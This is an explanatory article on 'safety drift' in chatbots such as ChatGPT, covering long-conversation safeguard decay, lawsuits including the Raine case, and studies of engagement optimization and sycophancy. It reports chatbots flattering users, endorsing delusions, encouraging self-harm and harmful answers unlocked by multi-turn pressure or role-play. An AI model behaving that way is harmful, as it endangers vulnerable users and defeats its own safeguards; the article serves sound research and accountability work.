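# Engagement optimization, memory and persistent personas as causes of safety drift in chatbots

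## Safety drift in chatbots and the two explanations offered for it

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies add safeguards to chatbots, through training or separate systems around the model, to prevent harmful replies and steer users in danger towards help. Safety drift is the weakening of these safeguards, which can happen during one long conversation, over months of use by the same person, or when the company replaces one version of the model with the next.

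People disagree about what causes safety drift. OpenAI has pointed to a technical limitation in its models, whose safety training becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Critics, who now include bereaved families and at least ten American states, blame the company for designing its product to bring users back and measuring whether it did. Much of the dispute depends on how these systems work, so that needs explaining first.

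### How companies build a chatbot

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing text and not much else. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions like it, because lists of questions also occur in the training text.

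*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the later stages of training. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example replies that the company considers ideal, written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal can represent almost anything that can be expressed as a number. OpenAI's examples include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like it.

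The relative weight of these signals matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose trainers score each reply by a weighted sum of two signals, accuracy and user approval. A blunt correction of the user's mistake scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the correction scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.62. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The numbers are invented, but in real training, too, a change in weighting can make a model more flattering without anybody having decided that it should be.

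A chatbot's weights stay fixed after training until the company releases a new version, but its context changes from reply to reply. The context is all the text the model receives when it generates a reply. It normally starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that users don't usually see. It then includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any notes about the user that the product has saved from past conversations, and the newest message. The weights and context determine the reply, apart from a little randomness in the choice of words. A long conversation therefore affects the model's replies by changing its context, without retraining it.

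Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, in which they give different versions to different users and compare how the users behave. OpenAI tests promising versions on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Such tests can only rank versions by what the company chooses to record.

### Safeguards and sycophancy

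Some of ChatGPT's safeguards are trained into the model and others operate outside it. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it trains its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy, and refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. It also uses classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories and block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and human reviewers examine conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes rate messages as less serious than they are and let through content they should have blocked.

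Sycophancy is agreement or flattery where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. It differs from validation, which means affirming what a user claims, feels or plans and is often the right thing to do. A grieving person, for example, may need to hear that grief makes sense. OpenAI gave an example of sycophancy in which a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and announces that he can drive around the clock. A chatbot that treats this as play and explores the idea with friendly curiosity could reinforce a belief that may get him killed.

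Sycophancy and safety drift overlap only in part. Praising a mediocre poem is sycophantic but does not weaken any safeguard. Sycophancy becomes a safety problem when the chatbot praises a delusion or a dangerous plan, and it counts as drift only if the chatbot would have resisted earlier.

### Three forms of drift

"Earlier" can mean three things. The first is earlier in the same conversation. OpenAI gave the standard example, in which ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long time give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The model's weights are the same for both answers, and only the context has grown.

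Drift across one user's conversations is harder to see, because each conversation may look acceptable by itself. Suppose a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and opens another the next day. If nothing carries over, the model receives the new question without the earlier warning, and a reply that would be harmless for most people may be wrong for this person. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to close that gap. Saved notes about the user might supply the missing warning, but OpenAI has also reported that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

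Safety behavior can also drift between model versions, when the weights or the system prompt change. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. New versions can also be safer than the ones they replace. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported automated test scores for a new version of its GPT-5 model and for the previous one. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%. On conversations that showed emotional reliance on the chatbot, it rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and graded the replies against its own rules, so these scores do not measure failure rates in ordinary use, but they suggest how much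 two successive versions of one product can differ.

The term "safety drift" is used in different ways. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on gaps in safety testing, applies it to risk that builds up over many turns or through persistent memory, so that tests of single replies miss it. This definition excludes changes between versions of a chatbot but includes deliberate attacks in which someone spreads a harmful request over a series of innocent-looking messages. A user in distress may put the same kind of pressure on a safeguard without meaning to.

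If a chatbot flatters the user in its first reply, this cannot be drift within a conversation or an effect of the conversation's length, because there is no earlier reply for it to have drifted from. If the product has inserted notes from past chats, the flattery may be drift across conversations, and one can check by sending the same message from a fresh account. If the fresh account also gets flattery, the next step is to compare the model with its previous version. An older version that would have objected points to drift between versions. If every version flatters in the same way, the fault was there from the start and is not drift.

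### How many users are at risk

The most widely cited figures on scale come from the same OpenAI publication of October 2025. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It separately estimated that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, calculated that 0.07% would be 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is 1.2 million.

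OpenAI's safety team produced these numbers by searching a statistical sample of conversations for signs of distress, using written definitions that outside clinicians had reviewed. Detecting anything so rare is error-prone. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warned that the percentages shouldn't be added together because the categories overlap, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

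OpenAI's estimate could also be too low. Mental health professionals who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because constant validation may be most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who by some studies make up 5% to 15% of the population. That is around a hundred times the 0.07%, but it counts everyone who might be susceptible, while the 0.07% counts only people who show signs in a particular week. The yearly total could be many times higher than the weekly one if most of the people showing signs each week are new, but not much higher if they are mostly the same people.

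Neither figure measures drift, because both describe the users rather than the replies they got, and any product with 800 million users would have some with psychosis. The evidence of harm during use is mainly individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at the *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. That count includes only the cases reporters could find, and it does not establish what caused the crises.

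### The Raine case and the two explanations

The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, did much to bring the question to public attention. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that over thousands of chats it became his closest confidant, and that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argues that, to the extent anything can count as the cause, his own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. The coordinated suits against the company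 were still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge was settling who would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

If the allegations are accurate, any of the three forms of drift could have contributed. The period lasted seven months and included many separate chats, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

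OpenAI published its account of long conversations on the day of the lawsuit, without naming the Raines. It wrote that safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its strongest form, this explanation does not depend on a bad motive. If safety training weakens in long contexts, a model built by a charity with no interest in repeat use should fail in the same way, and the remedy is better engineering. OpenAI added that its goal is not to hold people's attention and that it cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. By October it was reporting over 95% reliability on its own test of difficult long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that month, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model was better at detecting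 mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

The admission is also limited, because "may degrade" describes what happens without giving a mechanism and applies to only one of the three forms of drift.

Critics say the failure follows from what OpenAI chose to build. The Raines call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and list those choices: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. Their most specific allegation in the *First Amended Complaint* is that ChatGPT used to refuse outright when a user raised self-harm, but that in May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to make users feel heard and never quit the conversation. They argue that refusals end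 conversations, which is bad for a product that depends on engagement. They also allege that OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, and that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

If that is right, it is damning, but parts of it are open to question. A rise in use after a change of rules does not show that the change caused it, since a teenager whose condition is getting worse may also write more. The dates also conflict with OpenAI's statement that its models have been trained since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. A flat refusal is also not obviously safer for someone in crisis, who may just close the window.

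The wider claim does not depend on the Raines' dates. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in *Key Takeaways* that general-purpose chatbots can do the same psychological damage as companion chatbots, because companies design both to keep users engaged. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat the models' sycophancy as evidence of an effort to raise engagement and build dependency. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to a single argument. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and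 Oregon sued over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is consistent with the August statement, which disclaimed time spent and clicks but did not mention return visits. The two explanations are also compatible. A model whose safeguards weaken as conversations get longer does the most damage in a product that encourages long conversations. In that case, the weakening safeguards and the product's design each account for part of the harm.

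## How safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI wrote that safety training may degrade in long conversations but did not explain how. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms and tested some of them. This section starts with the evidence that safeguards weaken, which is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

### How large the decline is

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for something harmful, either medical advice that only a professional should give or information about building weapons. A separate program, Llama Guard, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By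 the sixth reply the range had fallen to 38–61%, and by the fifty-first to 15–44%.

The decline started around the second reply, so even short conversations were affected. The models are small by current standards, no human checked Llama Guard's labels, and few real users behave like the one in this test. The user also pushed again with each extra turn, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure.

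In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They gave each model excerpts of up to 20 messages and had another model grade its next reply. Then they added more of the original conversation before the excerpts. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies to suicidal users that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

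That is a substantial rise, but the self-harm test rests on 40 excerpts from six people. Only excerpts from late in a conversation had 350 earlier messages to add, so the two rates don't cover exactly the same cases, and the late excerpts may be harder. The tested models also never talked to these users. They continued conversations that an older model had already led astray, and they might never have reached that point by themselves.

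### Logs of delusional spirals

The excerpts came from a collection that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. It contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, from 19 users who reported psychological harm. In a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's delusional statements. The researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model look for them in every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the human raters' majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

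Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, even when the researchers accounted for how far along the conversation was. The researchers suggest that safeguards against this kind of talk may degrade over many turns. Romance may also keep people writing, which is closer to what OpenAI's critics believe. The study measured correlations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

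The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages contained violent thoughts about other people. The paper gives two different rates for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. None of these rates apply to ordinary users, since everyone in the sample had reported harm. The rates also don't compare early replies with late ones, so they don't measure drift directly.

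*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used the same kind of logs to study how chatbots and users influence each other. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each influenced the other fit the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The study was not a controlled experiment, but its findings make it harder to blame the user when a conversation goes wrong, because by the hundredth message, what the user writes may partly result from what the chatbot wrote earlier.

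### Early instructions in a growing context

A system prompt of 500 tokens makes up half of a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.5% of a context of 100,000. A language model predicts each token using attention, a calculation that assigns weights to the earlier tokens. These weights add up to one, so any weight given to new messages leaves less for the system prompt.

The idea predates the current dispute. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work in which Li and colleagues gave models a persona in the system prompt and found that it faded within a few turns. Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", a decline in the model's attention to the system prompt.

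More recent discussion often uses the broader term "context rot", meaning that models get worse at using their context as it fills up. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* cites May 2026 work by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In that work, leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came near the end of a long interaction. This doesn't fit the idea that models lose track of only the beginning of their context.

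Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Straight Arrow that another possible cause is "compaction", which some products use to free up space by replacing older parts of a conversation with an automatic summary. The summary can leave out important facts or preserve odd behavior from earlier in the conversation. This explanation is plausible but has no experimental support so far.

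Dilution can explain why a model stops following a written instruction, but it explains the loss of trained safeguards less well, because those are in the model's weights rather than the context. Length alone can't be enough either, since long technical text does not make models more agreeable. Dilution is therefore only a proposed explanation for why trained safeguards weaken in current chatbots.

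### One concession makes the next likelier

Each of a chatbot's replies becomes part of the context for its next one. If the chatbot has agreed with the user five times in a row, the most likely continuation is that it agrees again.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated this effect in 22 open-weight models. It used pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the model's first answer as either Yes or No and measured the effect on the second. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so any change in the second answer had to come from it.

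Armstrong measures how the first answer affects the second using the log-odds of Yes, which is the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The effect is the log-odds after a first Yes minus the log-odds after a first No. For example, if the model answers Yes to the second question 73% of the time after a Yes and 27% of the time after a No, the log-odds are about 1 and −1, and the effect is about 2.

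Each model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and most of the effect depended on a single direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Removing the direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model. However, for some pairs of questions, answering Yes to the first made a Yes to the second less likely, and in one model, changing the system prompt reversed how the model used the direction. The questions were also about everyday subjects, not safety.

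*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less tidy but more realistic test. It compared a model that received its own earlier transmissions with one that received the correct transmissions. Under a very detailed prompt, the model with its own history deteriorated within ten turns and never recovered, while the model with the corrected history stayed level for all 36 turns. One bare acknowledgment made another more likely. Under lighter prompts, the choice of history made no difference, so bad replies don't always lead to more bad replies.

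The evidence on safety is more indirect. In the long conversations Salmani and Lewis studied, the simulated user's messages gradually became less openly harmful, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the replies depended only on the latest message, they should have improved. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that earlier concessions were shaping later replies, though they caution that a message Llama Guard rates as safe may still serve the harmful goal.

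*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing matched conversations with and without a delusional premise. The premise made the odds of a model intervening 62% higher when the simulated user was mildly distressed, but made intervention less likely when the conversation reached its most dangerous phase. The paper calls what builds up between these points "narrative debt".

Earlier concessions probably don't fully explain why safeguards weaken. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of earlier messages from the effect of bad behavior in earlier replies. For GPT-5.4, after this adjustment, 100 extra messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the share expressing a bond with the user by about 6, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy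 or on actively facilitating harm, so these behaviors don't all worsen together.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting the air-traffic design. They would take a long conversation in which a model has made concessions, replace those concessions with refusals, and see whether the next reply becomes safer. Until someone does this with current chatbots, the mechanism is well supported in general, but the evidence that it weakens safeguards is only suggestive.

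### Drift away from the assistant character

A language model can imitate many characters, and chatbot training teaches it to keep to one, a helpful assistant. To measure how well models do this, Lu and colleagues recorded the internal states of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they played up to 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or an oracle, and as they answered normally. The difference between the average role-playing state and the average normal state is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

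Other language models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. The messages that caused the largest shifts included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

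This is good evidence that the subject of a conversation matters, but weaker evidence that safeguards weaken gradually as the conversation grows. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, and less on its earlier position.

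The shift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a criminal information broker and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Earlier turns can still matter because they shape what the user writes next. If the chatbot has encouraged someone's delusion for an hour, that person's next message is likely to be more extreme.

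Models also tended to give more harmful answers the further they were from the assistant character. Lu and colleagues followed each of 2,750 role-playing openings with 440 harmful questions, and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect) between the model's distance from that character after the opening and its rate of harmful answers. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

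To test whether the internal shift contributes to the harm, they prevented it. Their method, activation capping, replaces the model's internal state h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along the axis and τ is a minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves the state up to 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. In a replayed conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama had originally endorsed the user's suicidal hints. With capping, it recognized them as signs of serious distress.

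In these three models, researchers have measured the internal shift and used an intervention to link it to harm. But none of the three is a leading commercial model, and the users were simulated. Outside researchers can't measure ChatGPT's internal state, so it is unknown what part, if any, such a shift played in the cases now before the courts.

### Messages that look harmless one at a time

A conversation can also become dangerous without any change in the model. Suppose a user mentions that she has lost her job, later asks how to find a new home for her dog, and then asks how to write a simple will. Each message is ordinary, so a safeguard that checks messages one by one will pass all of them, even as the danger to the user grows.

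Simulations also suggest that safeguards weaken over several turns. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tested three chatbots that passed direct questions about a crisis, but all three failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated vulnerable users and found that risk typically built up over several turns, without a single catastrophic reply. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found similar results with a simulated user who moved from mildly unusual experiences to psychosis. The harm came from repeated agreement, which built the user's trust and left little room to question the delusion.

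OpenAI has accepted that this is a problem. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) says the company trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when interpreting a later request. It reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these numbers are hard to interpret. If the earlier model responded safely 20% of the time, a 50% relative improvement would raise that to 30%, and most replies would still be unsafe. If it started at 60%, the same improvement would raise it to 90%. OpenAI also doesn't say how many conversations it tested, how long they were, or whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. In October 2025 it had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations.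 A rate that high can't rise by half, so the May test must have used harder cases or a different standard, unless the model had become much worse in between.

The result suggests that more training can reduce the problem, so it is hard to treat the weakness as a fixed property of language models.

### Training and testing on short exchanges

Training makes good replies more likely in contexts similar to the training examples. If those examples contain one harmful request each, the model may learn to refuse such requests without learning to refuse them after 300 messages of intimate conversation. Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training relies on short, single-prompt examples, and that multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) makes the same criticism of testing.

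*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) audited 17 public chatbots in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted conversations in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then kept declining outside help. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, so a test of first replies alone would have found almost no difference between the products. But the most persistent chatbot kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and the least persistent through an average of 0.01. The chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's support. Dropping a referral at the first refusal is a poor safeguard, though repeating it ten times may not be ideal care either.

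Pushback has a similar effect in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager objected to an answer, failure rates on questions about diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless a system prompt identified the user as a teenager.

The gap in testing is therefore well documented, but that it causes drift is still an inference. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial chatbots, and none of these experiments compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on short conversations and the other on long ones.

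### Whether "degradation" explains anything

Critics can object that "degradation" describes a symptom, not its cause, and that a company that tested only short exchanges chose to do so. If a company explains that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, critics can ask why it didn't test them in long conversations.

The first part of the objection applies well to OpenAI's August 2025 statement, but less well to the research since then. Earlier replies and shifts in character affect open-weight models even in a laboratory, where there is no app and there are no users to retain, so at least some of the weakness does not depend on the product. It could still depend on how companies trained those models, including whether they rewarded agreeable replies.

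Long tests cost more than short ones, and using real conversations raises privacy problems. Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer histories in *DelusionEval*. But they estimate that their listed model runs cost about $3,500 in total, a very small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Straight Arrow reports that context rot affects all current models, but Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, reasonably argues that companies choose whether to tell users about it. Many chatbots now end every turn with another offer of help, and she also recommends giving people more natural ways to leave a conversation.

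A company might test only short exchanges simply because short tests are cheap and easy to grade, so that decision is not evidence of engagement optimization. It would look much worse if the company already knew that long conversations were dangerous and kept encouraging them. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations, but didn't say when.

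## What engagement optimization is and how it reaches a model

Engagement optimization means training, selecting or designing a product so that people use it more or return more often. The states suing OpenAI treat its models' sycophancy as evidence that the company did this. Whether that inference holds depends on what a company measures and how those measurements affect the model.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

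Users can approve of a single reply by pressing a thumbs-up or a heart, but few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart.

A preference is a choice between two replies to the same message. Companies often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose reply A over reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time. The scores are relative, so a poor reply can get the higher score because the alternative was worse.

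Time spent covers minutes, messages and conversation length. Retention is the rate at which users return. Thirty-day retention, for example, is the share of users who are active 30 days after their first conversation.

The user's welfare is whether using the chatbot leaves them better off, and none of the other four measures it. The usage log of someone who returns every day would look the same whether they were learning statistics or becoming more delusional.

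Even among the measures that companies can count, a change that greatly raises one may barely raise another. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model (a second model that predicts a score for each reply) picked the one to show. Picking replies likely to keep the user writing made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. Picking replies that users were unlikely to ask the chatbot to redo made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two criteria raised retention most, by 30.3%. A company can therefore optimize for retention and still truthfully say that it doesn't optimize for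 time spent.

### Three channels

A company can use these measurements to set the reward in training, choose which version to release, and design the product built around the model.

Retention makes a poor training reward because someone who comes back after a month may have read hundreds of replies, and the record doesn't show which of them influenced the return. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at Meta, where they built 15 versions of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, but they could not train on their engagement metrics directly, so they trained reward models as stand-ins.

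Choosing between versions is easier, because a company only has to run an A/B test and count how many users return to each version, without working out which replies brought them back.

Product design can raise engagement without changing the model's weights. Irvine and colleagues found that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and a two-second delay by about 6%, so faster replies should increase engagement. At Meta, users were active 1.7% more regularly when they could ask the chatbot for images. Other features, such as system prompts and memory, change the model's replies by adding text to its context.

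Each channel leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy. For example, removing a thumbs-up signal from training does not change a release process that favors the version with the best user retention.

### How added feedback changes which reply wins

Reweighting two reward signals can make a flattering reply beat a correction, and a little algebra gives the exact tipping point. If a company adds a user-feedback signal to a primary signal for accuracy and safety, the combined reward for a reply is

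R = (1 − w) × primary + w × feedback

where w is the share given to feedback. In an invented example, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.50 on feedback, while a validating reply scores 0.55 and 0.80. At w = 0.2 the candid reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60. At w = 0.4 the validating reply wins by 0.65 to 0.62. The two are level at w = 1/3, and above that the validating reply always wins.

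The tipping point depends on how far apart the replies score on each signal. The candid reply leads by 0.15 on the primary signal and trails by 0.30 on feedback, so the tipping point is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.30), or one third. If the candid reply led by only 0.05 on the primary signal, the tipping point would fall to one seventh. So a model can become more flattering because the company adds a feedback signal, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or because the primary signal gets worse at distinguishing candid replies from flattering ones.

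Training shifts the model towards the winning reply by degrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which a reply's probability after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βR), where β represents how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the example at w = 0.4, the validating reply's reward is only 0.03 higher than the other reply's. If the original model gives each reply half the time, the validating reply's share rises to 57% at β = 10 and to 82% at β = 50.

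Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior correlates positively with e^(βR) among the replies the original model would write. Training of this kind can therefore only amplify a tendency the model already has. It could not make a model validate false claims if the original model never did so.

### Choosing versions by retention

Engagement can shape a model even if no reward signal in training measures it. Suppose a company trains four candidate versions of a model purely for accuracy and safety. Data, settings and luck will still make them differ a little in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. If users return more often to agreeable chatbots, the version with the best retention will tend to be one of the more agreeable ones.

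The effect can build up over several releases. As an invented example, suppose the candidates' rates of inappropriate agreement have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with retention. The candidate with the highest retention out of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so choosing it raises inappropriate agreement by about 1 point (0.5 × 2 × 1). If each new set of four starts from the previous winner and the same happens each time, five releases add about 5 points, even though nobody trained for engagement and no single release looks alarming.

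Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for single replies. If a system writes several replies and shows the one with the highest score, as Chai's did, users see more of any behavior that is common among top-scoring replies. For example, if a fifth of all replies are validating and these always outscore the rest, the best of four is validating 59% of the time.

Extending this from replies to whole models is an analogy, and it only works if validation raises retention, which is a separate empirical question. Short tests also measure retention poorly, which weakens the selection. But if the effect exists, it would not appear in a list of the company's reward signals, so anyone looking for it would need the records of why the company released each version.

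### Training on hearts and on engagement

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used it to train three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Han and colleagues then gave the versions to different groups of real users, with at least a million messages per version.

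The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the version with zero weight, but its helpfulness score from another reward model fell by 16%. Its safety scores also fell somewhat. The replies became more cheerful but not longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The most important finding for safeguards is that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. Training on approval can thus weaken a safeguard even if nobody intends it. However, the study did not measure how often the models validated false claims, so its results don't show whether the extra cheerfulness came with more inappropriate agreement.

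Nie and colleagues used all three channels. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. The team compared new versions with the one in use in seven-day A/B tests, and added features such as image generation to the product. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

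Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Wrongful refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues count all of these changes as progress, and most of them probably are. But a necessary warning can also sound preachy, and the study didn't measure inappropriate agreement, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot also gave fewer necessary warnings. They report that every version had to pass safety checks before release. The study therefore shows that a company can successfully train a chatbot for engagement, but not how that training affects its safeguards.

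It also shows that too much optimization for engagement can reduce it. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet active users used it 2.9% less. The team then tried to keep that rate below 65%. They also decided against reinforcement learning on predicted thumbs-ups, partly because users tend to give these at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

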